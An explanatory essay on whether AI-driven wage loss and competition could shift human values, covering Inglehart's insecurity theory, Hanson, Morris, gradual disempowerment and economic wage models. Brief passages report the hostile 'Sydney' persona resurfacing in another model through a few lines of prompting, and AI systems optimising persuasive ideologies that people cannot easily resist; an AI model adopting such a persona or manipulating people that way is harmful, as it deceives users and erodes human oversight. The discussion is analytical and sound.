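# Would scarcity and competition in an AI economy change human values?

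## The claim that insecurity changes what people value

Artificial intelligence may lower what most people can earn from their work. If it does, people who no longer feel sure of a livelihood may come to care less about free speech, tolerance and the fate of strangers, and more about order, prices and their own group. This prediction follows from the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart's version of modernization theory, the view that economic development changes a society's values and institutions in broadly predictable ways. Inglehart (1934–2021) founded the World Values Survey, which together with a related European project has covered more than 100 countries since 1981.

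Inglehart's central concept is existential security, the sense that one can take survival and a livelihood for granted. This is unrelated to existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who grew up in rich democracies after the Second World War had more existential security than any generation before them, thanks to fast growth, welfare states and peace between the major powers. Inglehart attributed the later spread of environmentalism, gender equality and tolerance of gay people and foreigners to this security. He also thought this process could reverse, and in 2017 and 2018 he argued that AI might help cause that.

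### The scarcity and socialization hypotheses

Inglehart introduced the theory in *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971) with two imaginary people. The first is a man lost in a desert who thinks only of water. Once he has water, he looks for food. When he has enough food, he builds up a reserve, and later he may want expensive things to impress his acquaintances. The second is a miser who grew up poor and still hoards long after becoming rich.

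The man in the desert illustrates the scarcity hypothesis, which is that people give the highest priority to their most pressing needs, so insecurity makes material goals more important to them. Inglehart (2007), in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self-Expression Values*, likens this to diminishing marginal utility, the economic rule that an extra unit of a good is worth less to someone who already has plenty. He assumes that virtually everyone wants freedom, but that insecure people rank it lower. The miser illustrates the socialization hypothesis, which is that basic values mostly reflect conditions before adulthood and change little afterwards.

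Taken separately, the hypotheses imply that values change at very different speeds. If a 45-year-old translator's fees halved because her clients used AI, the scarcity hypothesis alone would predict that her priorities would shift within months, and shift back when work picked up. Under the socialization hypothesis alone, she would keep the outlook of her own secure childhood however poor she became. The change would appear in her ten-year-old daughter, who would be growing up in a household that worried about the rent, and society as a whole would hardly change until the daughter's generation had replaced the mother's.

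Inglehart combines the two, expecting a quick response to current conditions, which fades when they improve, on top of a slow change as generations replace each other. He estimates that the first people raised under new conditions reach voting age after ten or fifteen years, and that they take decades more to dominate the electorate. By this estimate, a lasting fall in wages starting in 2027, for example, would reduce concern for free speech relative to order and stable prices in every age group within a year or two, with a more durable change from around 2040. It should also reverse the difference between generations. In 1970 young Europeans gave free speech a much higher priority than their grandparents did. After a long decline in security, the young should be more likely than the old to put order and stable prices first.

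### How researchers measure values

Researchers use several overlapping measures, and a result on one does not automatically carry over to another.

| Measure | What it contrasts | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Materialist and postmaterialist values | Priority for order and economic stability, against priority for free speech, participation and self-expression | Which two of four goals matter most: order, more say in government, fighting rising prices, or free speech? |
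| Survival and self-expression values | Security and conformity, against tolerance, trust and free choice | Can you trust most people, or do you need to be very careful? |
| Authoritarian values | A preference for order, conformity and strong authority, with force if necessary, against personal autonomy | Would greater respect for authority be good, bad, or don't you mind? |
| Schwartz's basic values | Among others, security, conformity and tradition, against independence and novelty | How much like you is someone who thinks it important to live in safe surroundings? |

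Inglehart's four-goal question dates from a 1970 survey of Western Europe. GESIS's *Value Orientation (Inglehart Materialism/Postmaterialism Items)*, a page from the German social science archive, gives the full wording. Interviewers ask what the country's goals should be for the next ten or fifteen years, and respondents have to choose because almost everybody approves of all four. Someone who picks maintaining order and fighting rising prices counts as a materialist, someone who picks protecting free speech and giving people more say in government counts as a postmaterialist, and anyone who picks one from each pair counts as mixed. In West Germany in 1970, 43 percent chose the materialist pair and 10 percent the postmaterialist one. The other 47 percent were mixed or didn't give a full answer.

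None of the four goals in this index mentions jobs or pay, which is a gap for a question about AI and wages. GESIS lists extra goals that include greater job security and higher salaries, but only for the 1970 survey. A respondent who fears losing her job to software can express that fear only indirectly, if at all, through her view on inflation or public order.

Survival and self-expression values span a wider range of attitudes than the materialist index. Inglehart and his colleague Christian Welzel derived the dimension from countries' average answers using factor analysis, which identifies answers that tend to go together. Inglehart reports that the materialist index correlates with the survival end at 0.87, the view that homosexuality is never justifiable at 0.78 and distrust of other people at 0.56. Two attitudes that few would call illiberal also correlate with the survival end: that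 the government should ensure that everyone is provided for (0.69), and that technology deserves more emphasis (0.78). Because these are correlations between national averages, they describe how Sweden differs from Nigeria but don't directly show how a Swede's values change when she loses her job.

Some survey questions about authoritarian values belong to a different dimension from survival values. *Inglehart's values*, a list of survey items from the Institute for Futures Studies (IFFS) in Stockholm, puts questions about respect for authority and whether children should learn obedience under the dimension that runs from traditional to secular-rational values. A country could therefore become more deferential without moving much on the survival scale, and a study that used only that scale might miss the change.

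The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values, among them security, conformity, self-direction (independent thought and action), power, benevolence towards people one knows, and universalism, which means concern for all people and for nature. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. In his terms, Inglehart's claim is that insecurity moves people towards security and conformity and away from self-direction and universalism. Schwartz's finer division is useful because someone might become more anxious about safety and remain just as kind to strangers.

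### Cohort, period and life-cycle effects

Suppose a survey finds that seventy-year-olds throw away less food than twenty-year-olds. The older people may have grown up when food was scarce and kept the habit of not wasting it. That would be a cohort effect, a difference due to when people were born. Or people may become thriftier as they age, which would be a life-cycle effect. If there is a recession in the year of the survey, both groups will waste less than usual. This is a period effect, caused by current conditions that affect everyone.

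Researchers cannot tell a cohort effect from a life-cycle effect with a single survey. Repeating the survey for decades helps, because they can see whether the twenty-year-olds become thrifty as they grow old. But they still cannot fully separate the effects of cohort, ageing and changing times, because a person's age always equals the survey year minus the year of birth. If a cohort looks unchanged after thirty years, its values may be stable, or the effects of ageing and changing times may have cancelled out. Inglehart responds with evidence from low-income countries that had little growth over five decades. Young and old people there hold much the same values, which would be odd if ageing alone made people materialist.

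If insecurity has a period effect on values, any damage from AI should disappear once livelihoods are secure again, but a cohort effect would last for the lifetimes of the people who grew up in the bad years.

### The authoritarian reflex

In *Trump and the Populist Authoritarian Parties* (2017), Inglehart and Pippa Norris, a political scientist at Harvard, argue that insecurity not only makes people worry about prices but also sets off an "authoritarian reflex", in which they close ranks behind strong leaders, conform rigidly to their group's norms and reject outsiders. They trace this reflex to a past when most humans lived just above starvation. If a territory grew only enough food for one tribe and a second tribe moved in, one of them might not survive, so hostility to newcomers was a realistic strategy. They think modern voters still react this way when their security declines, even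 though a modern economy does not have a fixed supply of food.

Inglehart and Norris's starkest example is Germany. The Nazis won less than 3 percent of the vote in 1928, when conditions were relatively secure, and 44 percent in 1933, after the Great Depression began. But as they point out, the Depression also brought the New Deal to the United States and similar programmes to parts of Western Europe. Insecurity alone therefore cannot explain whether a country turns to a dictator or a welfare state. Inglehart and Norris also do not think poverty predicts which individuals vote for populists. In their view, cultural backlash explains who votes for authoritarian parties, and declining security explains why more people do so than thirty years earlier.

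### Inglehart's forecast of Artificial Intelligence Society

The same article contains the forecast about AI. Inglehart and Norris describe a stage of development that follows the agrarian, industrial and service economies, which they call "Artificial Intelligence Society". Inglehart repeated the argument in *Cultural Evolution* (2018) and devoted the book's closing chapter to the subject.

The argument depends on workers' bargaining power. Factories needed large numbers of workers, who could organise, strike and elect governments that taxed the rich and built welfare states. In a service economy, employers reward education, and people without much of it have little leverage. AI extends the problem to educated workers, because software can replace lawyers, doctors and programmers. Markets for knowledge products also tend to have a single winner. A manufacturer can sell a cheap car to people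 who cannot afford an expensive one, but an extra copy of the best program costs almost nothing, so nobody has a reason to buy the second best. Inglehart and Norris conclude that, if left to the market, nearly all the gains go to a small group at the top, while the majority do precarious work for them as gardeners, waiters, nannies and hairdressers. In lecture slides from the same year, *Trump and the Xenophobic Populist Parties*, Inglehart (2017) wrote of "an economy that doesn't need a human workforce".

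According to the older theory, spreading insecurity would then weaken cultural openness and democracy. Postmaterialists come mainly from the secure and educated part of the population, so a technology that makes educated work insecure would, unlike the earlier decline of factory work, hit the group that has led the change in values since the 1960s.

This can happen in a rich society too. Inglehart contrasts the present with the 1930s and writes that today's insecurity "does not result from objective scarcity", since rich countries have abundant resources, but from growing inequality. The condition he describes can be called competitive scarcity, in which people must compete for a livelihood that has become hard to earn even if the economy as a whole is rich. He had applied the same reasoning to Kuwait in 2007, where he did not expect much postmaterialism despite the oil wealth, because incomes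 were unequal, government was ineffective, and many Kuwaitis had not grown up taking survival for granted.

The forecast is therefore conditional. Governments could tax the gains and pay for useful work in health care, education, research and the arts, and Inglehart and Norris think that a coalition of "the 99 percent" is likely to emerge in the long run. They also see an obstacle that postmaterialists helped create. Once left-wing parties took up the environment and gender equality, they gave redistribution less priority, and many working-class voters moved to the right. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Age of Insecurity*, Inglehart (2018) warned that democracy "could wither away" if rich countries stayed on their current course.

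The claims about jobs in these works reflect the years in which they appeared. In 2017 Inglehart and Norris wrote that AI was replacing lawyers who did legal research, and they blamed it for growing unemployment and a 30 percent fall in American law school enrolment between 2010 and 2015. They also wrote that employment in high technology was not growing, partly because computers increasingly wrote computer programs. General-purpose chatbots were still five years away, and the fall in enrolment followed a financial crisis, so AI was probably a minor cause at most. The income figures are also inconsistent, since the real incomes of American graduates had stagnated since 1991 according to the article but declined according to the book. By 2018 American unemployment was 4.1 percent, and Inglehart argued that this figure concealed poorly paid jobs and people who had given up looking for work.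 The account exaggerated what AI had done by 2017. Software can now draft legal documents and write programs, but this does not establish whether it pushes wages down.

### What would count for and against the forecast

Inglehart, Miller and Woods write in *The Silent Revolution in Reverse* (2018) that value change "is now moving in reverse". Their example is the 2016 American election, in which pure materialists were nearly four times as likely to vote for Donald Trump as for Hillary Clinton, and pure postmaterialists were fourteen times as likely to vote for Clinton as for Trump. These figures show that values divided the voters, but not that anyone's values had changed, let alone that insecurity had changed them.

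Following the same people over time would provide better evidence. It would support the scarcity hypothesis if people who lose income or job prospects move towards materialist or authoritarian answers and similar people who keep theirs do not. Support for the socialization hypothesis would also require evidence that people who grow up in bad years remain different after conditions improve. Since the theory is about how secure people feel, the effect should be weaker where a welfare state cushions the loss.

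The theory would be weakened if people became less secure, and felt it, but adults' values did not change within a few years and young people's had not changed after about fifteen. It would also be weakened if people who give authoritarian answers after losing a job had given the same answers before. If insecure people demanded higher taxes on the rich but remained as tolerant as ever, that would be evidence against the authoritarian reflex, though the scarcity hypothesis could survive. If AI does not make livelihoods insecure, the forecast's economic claim is wrong and its claim about values remains untested.

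All such tests face the difficulty that the theory is hard to refute, as Inglehart's exchange with the sociologist Robert Brym shows. Brym treated Russia as a case against the theory, because years of economic growth had not made Russians postmaterialist. In *After Postmaterialism*, Inglehart (2016) replied that real income per head had fallen by more than 40 percent between 1989 and 1998 and by 2015 was only 10 percent above its 1989 level. He added that crime, inequality, falling male life expectancy and the collapse of a belief system had also damaged security, and that values take decades to follow in any case. These points are reasonable, but together they let a defender attribute a missing change to the time lag and an unexpected one to some part of security that income does not capture. A fair test therefore requires deciding in advance how to measure insecurity without looking at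 the values themselves, and how many years to wait.

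## Theories of how competition could change values

Inglehart's theory concerns people who feel insecure. Competition could also change a society's values without changing anyone's mind, or leave them unchanged while governments and employers start ignoring them. In a hypothetical port with 1,000 adults, 600 put free speech before public order and 400 put order first. Then the port automates, and most of the dockers lose their jobs.

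Within a year, 100 people might switch from free speech to order, which would divide the town evenly. They would be adjusting their priorities to their needs, as Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis predicts, and might switch back if work returned. Change through upbringing, which Inglehart's socialization hypothesis describes, is slower. Suppose that no adult changes, but 60 percent of the children who grow up after the automation put order first. Each year the 20 oldest residents die, 12 of them supporters of free speech, and 20 young adults take their place, 8 of them supporters. Free speech loses four supporters a year, so the town is evenly divided 25 years after the first of these children come of age. Both processes can occur in a rich town, because competitive scarcity can make people insecure even without absolute poverty.

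Selection could produce the same even split without any adult changing their view or any child differing from its parents. The people who put order first would only need larger families, or more newcomers who agreed with them. If their numbers grew one percent a year faster than the other side's, the two sides would be equal after about 40 years. Selection happens only if some values bring more children, money or imitators than others. Change through upbringing doesn't require this, because the young replace the old whatever the old believed.

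Alternatively, all 600 may still put free speech first but have lost their leverage. When the port needed dockers, a strike over the closure of a newspaper stopped trade until the council gave in. The automated cranes would keep working through a strike. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could cause people to lose their leverage in this way across whole economies and states.

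### Robin Hanson's foragers and farmers

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, tried to explain why people become more accepting of divorce and homosexuality, and care less about religion, patriotism and authority, as their countries get richer. In *My Political Hypothesis* (2010), he wrote that it is hard to see why such attitudes would be more useful to a rich person than to a poor one, and suggested that they are left over from an older way of life.

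For most of their history, humans were foragers, who hunted and gathered in small mobile bands. They shared food, made decisions as a group and united against anyone who tried to dominate them. Farming, which began roughly ten thousand years ago, required people to work hard, save, defend property and accept rank. Hanson thinks this felt unnatural and that farming societies made people live this way through fear, religion and pressure to conform. He supposes these pressures work better on the poor. When industry made people rich, the pressures weakened and people drifted back towards forager attitudes, except at work, where they still accept bosses and rankings.

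Hanson admits that the hypothesis has "a gaping hole". Rich farmers could have used their money to become hyper-farmers, more pious and hierarchical than before, and he could not at first say why they didn't. Inglehart's authoritarian reflex would explain why if fear makes people submit to rulers and norms, but then Hanson's account would depend on Inglehart's and add little independent support for it.

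Hanson ran a rough test in *Staying Like Foragers* (2026). He asked three large language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods and to classify them. Of the changes they could classify, 89 percent in the last century moved towards forager ways, compared with 59 and 65 percent in the two centuries before it and 37 percent between 1400 and 1726. This is weak evidence, because the same models chose and judged the changes, and they may have absorbed the generalisations that Hanson wanted to test. The figures also don't show what happens when people get poorer, which is what matters if wages fall.

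Hanson expects that case to arise. In *Keynes' Forager Future* (2012), he discusses John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that within a century people would have satisfied their absolute needs and could stop treating avarice as a virtue. Hanson replies that high incomes last only until some technology lets the population grow faster than wealth. He suggests that this technology could be the brain emulation, or em, a computer model of a particular person's brain with that person's skills and habits. An employer could train one em for a job and then copy it a million times. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson says that once ems made from about 1,000 people compete for jobs, and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to them, almost all wages would fall to within a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Most ems would then earn close to subsistence pay and work perhaps 12 hours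 of each day as they experience it.

Poverty on this scale would restore the conditions under which farmer norms worked. Hanson suggests in *Forage vs Farm Future* (2010) that low incomes would help fear-based norms take hold, and that religious ems might more readily accept deletion when a more efficient version appeared.

The poor majority in Hanson's forecast are software ("ems"). Biological humans "live comfortably on the margins" of em society, and their lives don't change greatly. By Hanson's logic, these humans would have no reason to return to farmer norms and might become even more forager-like. His forecast therefore supports a prediction about human voters only if those voters also fall close to subsistence, a far greater loss than Inglehart's theory requires. It is also unclear how frightened the ems would be, since Hanson says they need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness.

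Part of the change he describes would come from selection. Employers would copy the most productive workers, and he expects these to be more often married, religious and conscientious than people today. Em society could become devout even if no em converted. This could happen quickly, because he thinks the em economy might double every few weeks.

Hanson also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. That now looks unlikely, since AI systems that aren't brain emulations already do a good deal of professional work. These systems may have no forager inclinations that poverty could suppress.

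### Ian Morris on energy and values

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris divides the past in much the same way, but he thinks that each era's values suited its means of getting energy. Bisin (2019), in *The Evolution of Value Systems*, describes the book as a large-scale history of modes of production and their moral consequences, especially for attitudes to inequality and violence. According to Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, Morris finds that societies tolerate less violence between people as they capture more energy per head, and that tolerance of economic, political and gender hierarchy rises from foraging to farming, then falls with fossil fuels.

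Morris explained the reasons in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2022), *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*. Foragers have to keep moving to find food, which limits how they can organise themselves, and nearly all forager societies are egalitarian. Farmers need roads, ports and irrigation, and top-down organisation was the most successful way to provide them. In Britain, a different arrangement became more successful as wealth came from the Atlantic trade and then from coal. The country did well under a parliament that could agree to fund the state, so people asked whether it would do better still if more of them could vote. By the end of the nineteenth century, people were starting to see anyone who defended slavery as a crackpot.

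Morris writes, "Energy flows set up the costs and benefits of any decision you make," but he denies that energy determines what people believe. Individuals who hold on to unproductive values lose wealth and influence, and a society that does so may lose a war. This pressure requires rivalry but not poverty, since Victorian Britain was getting richer while its values changed. The shift in values took millennia with farming and about two centuries with industry.

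In *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems* (2015), Hanson agrees that selection shaped forager and farmer values but doubts that it shaped industrial ones. Foragers and farmers were so poor that a small advantage let one culture replace another, and this continued for hundreds or thousands of generations. Industry has lasted for fewer than a dozen generations, most of them too rich for poverty to eliminate many people. The low birth rates of rich countries are also hard to explain as an adaptation, though Morris answers that their long-run effects have yet to appear. Hanson adds that, according to research with the World Values Survey, successful nations did not displace others, and the same people changed their values as they grew richer. Inglehart would attribute more of the change to new generations, but on either account selection was not the main cause.

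Morris's theory has two different implications for AI. An automated economy would probably use more energy per person, so the historical pattern gives no reason to expect a return to the values of farming societies. But Morris argues that the pattern arose because industrial societies benefited from giving many people freedom and a say in government. If machines did the productive work, that benefit could disappear no matter how much energy the economy used.

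### States and firms that no longer need workers

Kulveit and colleagues argue that modern societies serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because firms and governments cannot function without human labour. Pay for work has made up about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent, and firms depend on people as both workers and customers. If AI does the work, people lose their pay and, unless governments redistribute the money, their influence as customers too. Competition makes this hard to resist, since a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. People also stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, which increases the need for AI to do them.

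Governments depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to educate citizens and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a highly automated state to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can keep the loyalty of the elite and the army without asking much of its citizens. Citizens of such a state have less bargaining power. If a government raises 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages, a month-long general strike costs it almost 7 percent of a year's revenue. If it raises 10 percent that way and automated production continues, the same strike costs less than 1 percent. The government could wait out the strike, and might also use AI to police the strikers.

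Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive when a state has other sources of income. But a fully automated state would not need people to run its ministries and police, as every oil state still does.

This mechanism can operate even if living standards don't fall. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy and people struggle to meet basic needs. Redistribution would protect incomes but make people dependent on the state, which would gain economic leverage over them. The speed of the change would depend on how fast firms and governments automated, and Kulveit and colleagues give no timetable for that.

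The claims about culture are more speculative. On this view, ideas and customs compete to spread. Until now they have all depended on people to carry them, so a custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. That limit weakens once AI systems can create and pass on culture. AI systems can also test far more versions of an ideology or conspiracy theory to find the ones people struggle most to resist. An early case is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then reproduce the personality in another company's model. The harm was small, and developers now usually adjust their products to prevent this, so the case also shows that people can notice and suppress such a pattern.

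None of this implies that citizens would become more authoritarian. People could value free speech as much as ever in a state that had stopped listening to them, although they might eventually give up norms that no longer benefited them.

### Value erosion, and reasons to doubt it

Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, coined the term "value erosion" for the danger that competition permanently destroys much of what would have made the future good. Guive Assadi of the Center for the Governance of AI examines the argument at length in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, which describes a world that develops through competition in a direction "almost no one would have chosen". His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years,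 most foragers had to move, die or take up farming.

Assadi lists three things that could stop such a process. A world government could ban harmful practices that give an advantage, states could agree not to use them, or defence could be so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its rivals. If the chance of lacking each of these is 70 percent, given that the earlier ones are missing, the chance of lacking all three is about 34 percent. The chance of an unchosen future is then at least 34 percent, but only if lacking all three makes such a future inevitable. Assadi recommends no particular figures, and he warns that a world government could become a tyranny with no outside world to compare it with.

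He also explains why people in rich countries may underrate selection. They are wealthy enough to keep practices that put them at a disadvantage, such as, in his view, restricting nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels. Technology also changes too fast for any set of institutions to displace all the others before the conditions that favour it disappear. Both are reasons to expect little selection among human populations during a few decades of falling wages. Selection could be much faster among firms, and faster still among software that can copy itself.

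Competition need not favour harsh values, because a group whose members trust each other can beat one whose members cheat. Kulveit and colleagues accept that competition between communities has restrained the most destructive customs. Morris told Wiblin and Harris that rulers who took power by force then suppressed violence among their subjects, because they wanted people to farm and pay taxes. Assadi mentions that selection might make digital minds enjoy their work more, though he thinks it might equally make them fear failing at it. But cooperation helps only those who have something to offer each other, so it doesn't protect people whose labour nobody needs. A group can also be generous to its own members and brutal to outsiders.

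A group may also be able to compete without changing its values. A monastery can sell beer as competitively as any brewery and spend the profits on prayer. Assadi credits Carl Shulman with an early version of this argument, in which a group does whatever wins until it is safe from rivals and then pursues what it cares about. AI might help, because a system that doesn't age and can correct errors in its own memory could preserve a set of goals indefinitely. But a group has to use some of its resources to guard its values. The monastery has to make sure that its managers don't come to care more about beer than about prayer, which an ordinary brewery doesn't have to do. If this takes few resources, values could survive strong competition for a very long time.

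### Which mechanisms surveys can test

Surveys can test adjustment and upbringing fairly directly. They can detect some of the effects of selection, but they reveal little about lost leverage.

| Mechanism | What happens to the answers of the same adults | What else researchers would need |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment to need | They change soon after security falls, and change back if it recovers | A comparison with similar people who stayed secure |
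| Upbringing | They change little, but people who grew up in bad years answer differently for life | Several decades of surveys |
| Selection | They stay the same while the population's average moves | Birth rates, migration and the growth of firms |
| Lost leverage | They may stay the same | Evidence on how governments and employers respond to people's demands |

The second column requires a panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly. With a repeated cross-section, which asks a new sample the same questions each time, researchers can mistake selection for adjustment. If the port's more liberal residents moved to the capital, the town's average would shift towards order even though nobody had changed their mind.

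Inglehart's theory and the argument about lost leverage also make different predictions for a country that automates most jobs and pays everyone a generous, reliable income. If Inglehart is right, its people should remain tolerant and attached to free speech, because they still feel secure. Kulveit and colleagues would expect them to lose influence anyway, and a survey of their values might not detect the loss.

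## Whether AI would lower wages and make people insecure

Inglehart expected AI to leave most people in poorly paid, precarious work. Economists disagree about this, because automation pushes wages both up and down. The economist Philip Trammell, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, defines full automation as a state in which AI and robots can make everything people like to consume at a lower cost than that of the human labour that goes into it today. He points out that in almost any economic model, this would greatly raise output and greatly reduce labour's share, the fraction of output that workers receive as pay. Total pay is output multiplied by labour's share. Suppose workers get 60 of the 100 units that an economy produces. If output grows tenfold, their total pay halves to 30 units if their share drops to 3 percent, but doubles to 120 if it drops only to 12 percent.

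### A model in which pay halves

A small model shows how wages could fall:

output = F^a × N^(1−a)

F is the amount of a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land. N is the amount of labour, counting a unit of AI labour the same as a unit of human labour. In a competitive market, a is the fraction of output that goes to the resource's owners, here 0.3, and a unit of labour earns what one more unit would add to output, which is (1−a) × (F/N)^a.

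At the start, F and N both equal 1 and all the labour is human. Output is 1 and the wage is 0.70. Then AI adds nine units of labour, raising N to 10. Output rises to 10^0.7, or about 5.01, but the wage falls to 0.7 × 10^−0.3, or about 0.35. Ten times as much labour now works the same land, so one more worker adds only about half as much as before.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1.00 | 5.01 |
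| Pay of human workers | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Income of the AI's owners | 0 | 3.16 |
| Income of the resource's owners | 0.30 | 1.50 |

Human pay has dropped from 70 to 7 percent of output, although people do the same work as before. But if a government took 10 percent of the new output and shared it among the workers, they would get 0.50 on top of their wage of 0.35. Their total of 0.85 would be more than the 0.70 they started with, and a 7 percent share would be enough to bring them back to 0.70. So whether these workers face scarcity depends on how the economy distributes its output.

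The size of the fall depends heavily on a, the fixed resource's share. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses the same kind of function but sets this share at 0.1. Multiplying labour by ten then lowers the wage by only about a fifth, and with a share of zero the wage wouldn't fall at all. Trammell thinks the share is close to zero in today's economies, because the owners of natural resources receive little of the output. A share of 0.3 is more realistic for a short period in which power stations and grid connections are also hard to add.

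General productivity growth raises wages. If new technology doubled the output from any given amount of land and labour, the wage would return to 0.70. Productivity would take 35 years to double at 2 percent annual growth, or a little over seven at 10 percent. But the amount of AI labour would probably keep growing too. If N grew by 30 percent a year, productivity would have to grow by about 8 percent a year to stop the wage from falling. Such rates are far above anything rich countries have sustained, though AI might make them possible. Korinek and Suh find that automating research raises the returns to every input, including human labour.

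### When wages rise instead

In the model, AI is a perfect substitute for a human worker. If people and machines instead complement each other a little, and no fixed resource limits output, wages rise. Trammell gives an example that simplifies to output = (√K + √L)², where K is the amount of machinery, adjusted for quality, and L is labour. With one unit of each, output is 4 and the wage is 2. With 100 units of machinery and still one unit of labour, output is 121 and the wage is 11. Workers earn more than five times as much, although their share of output has fallen from 50 to 9 percent. Output also depends little on them, since the machines alone would produce 100.

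*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds the same combination in a different model, where the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Labour's share of income falls once the elasticity exceeds 1, but wages fall only when it exceeds about 3. Between those values, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of total income.

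In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) gives a more general argument against falling wages. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do all the work people do if it has enough computing power. He imagines moving a small, representative group of workers into a zone without AI, where they produce what they produced before AGI. If average pay outside the zone were lower than it was before AGI, the move would increase total output. A competitive economy would already have made any change that increased output, so average pay cannot have fallen.

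Restrepo acknowledges that the argument requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce resources. In the model above, land is also scarce. A zone with a tenth of the workers would need a tenth of the land and would produce 0.10, but AI has raised the rent on that land to 0.15, more than the zone's entire output. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land. His conclusion also concerns the average, so some workers could lose a great deal even if it is correct.

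Wages can fall even without perfect substitution or scarce land. Trammell describes an economy in which investors choose between tools for human workers and production that needs no workers. A haulage firm, for example, might buy better lorries for its drivers or build an automated warehouse. If warehouse technology improves much faster, the firm invests in the warehouse, and the drivers produce less because their lorries get old.

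### Pay below subsistence

In principle, wages could fall below what a person needs to live. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a precedent from before industrialisation, when land was fixed and the population grew whenever there was food to spare, so pay fell until it was just enough to keep people alive. Industry then made labour the scarce input, and wages rose with output.

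AI could make labour plentiful again, but without human needs setting a floor on wages. In the past, the population stopped growing when wages fell to subsistence. Companies, however, would keep adding AI workers as long as each one earned more than it cost to run. If running one cost less than feeding a person, a human competing with it would earn less than subsistence. Hanson uses the same reasoning to forecast low pay for ems (emulated human brains).

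The timing is much less certain. A commenter on Trammell's essay, who had defended the prediction in an article, calls the conditions for "eventual below subsistence wages" fairly plausible. In the model with a = 0.3 and no productivity growth, the wage falls to a tenth of its old level once labour has multiplied about 2,150 times, which would take 11 years if labour doubled every year. With a = 0.1, labour would have to multiply ten billion times, which would take 33 years at the same rate. Productivity growth would delay the fall in both cases or prevent it. Trammell defends ignoring natural resources only for economies "not too far from current margins", so he could be right about the next decade even if the commenter is right about the next century.

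Timing also matters in Korinek and Suh's simulations, which divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Wages fall when automation, which leaves more people competing for the remaining tasks, outpaces investment, which gives people more equipment to work with. If AI can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but many difficult tasks remain and wages start growing again around the ninth year.

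Trammell accepts that wages might stagnate after full automation but calls Korinek and Suh's calculation of the wage level "misguided". They fit a formula to today's economy, then make machines perfect substitutes for people while holding another number in the formula constant. Trammell sees no reason to hold that number constant, and other choices would produce almost any wage.

He also rejects a popular version of the argument, in which nobody will hire a person if a robot can do the same job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He replies that electricity will become expensive if a kilowatt-hour can do a day's valuable work. Restrepo makes the same point about computing power. A worker who saves a company scarce computing time is worth what that time would have cost.

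### Expertise and human contact

These models reveal little about which workers would lose. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the MIT researchers Autor and Thompson argue that this depends on which of a job's tasks a machine takes over. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine work that computers could automate. Over about four decades, accounting clerks' wages rose 39 percent while their employment fell 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages fell 13 percent while their employment rose 175 percent. Software took over the easy parts of accounting, such as filing and arithmetic, so fewer people were qualified for what remained. In warehouses, it took over the difficult parts, such as tracking stock and calculating prices, so many more people could do the rest.

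Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by the rarity of the words in task descriptions. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent. They expect, for example, that if AI makes diagnosis easy, doctors' pay will fall and nurses who take over some of the work will earn more.

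Autor and Thompson describe two possible futures. In the more hopeful one, AI creates jobs that nobody can yet imagine, as earlier technology did. About 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that had not existed in 1940. But the new jobs usually go to different people from those who lost the old ones, and in the Industrial Revolution half a century passed before working-class living standards began to rise. In the other future, human labour is no longer scarce at all, and most people have nothing to sell. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that in 2030 most adults will still work for a living in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050.

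Both scenarios are open to objections. The machines of the last century could not learn the new jobs they helped create, but a general AI might learn them as quickly as people do. Autor and Thompson concede that they developed their framework for partial automation. The other scenario may go too far, since Restrepo argues that people keep some economic value as long as computing power is scarce. People might still earn too little to live on if land or energy became very expensive.

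The economist Alex Imas proposes in *What will be scarce?* that some work will stay scarce because customers want a person to do it. As people grow richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on standard goods and a larger share on services and on things that others cannot have. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and less than 2 percent do today, as workers moved into manufacturing and then services. Imas expects a similar move into what he calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and crafts. These fields already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

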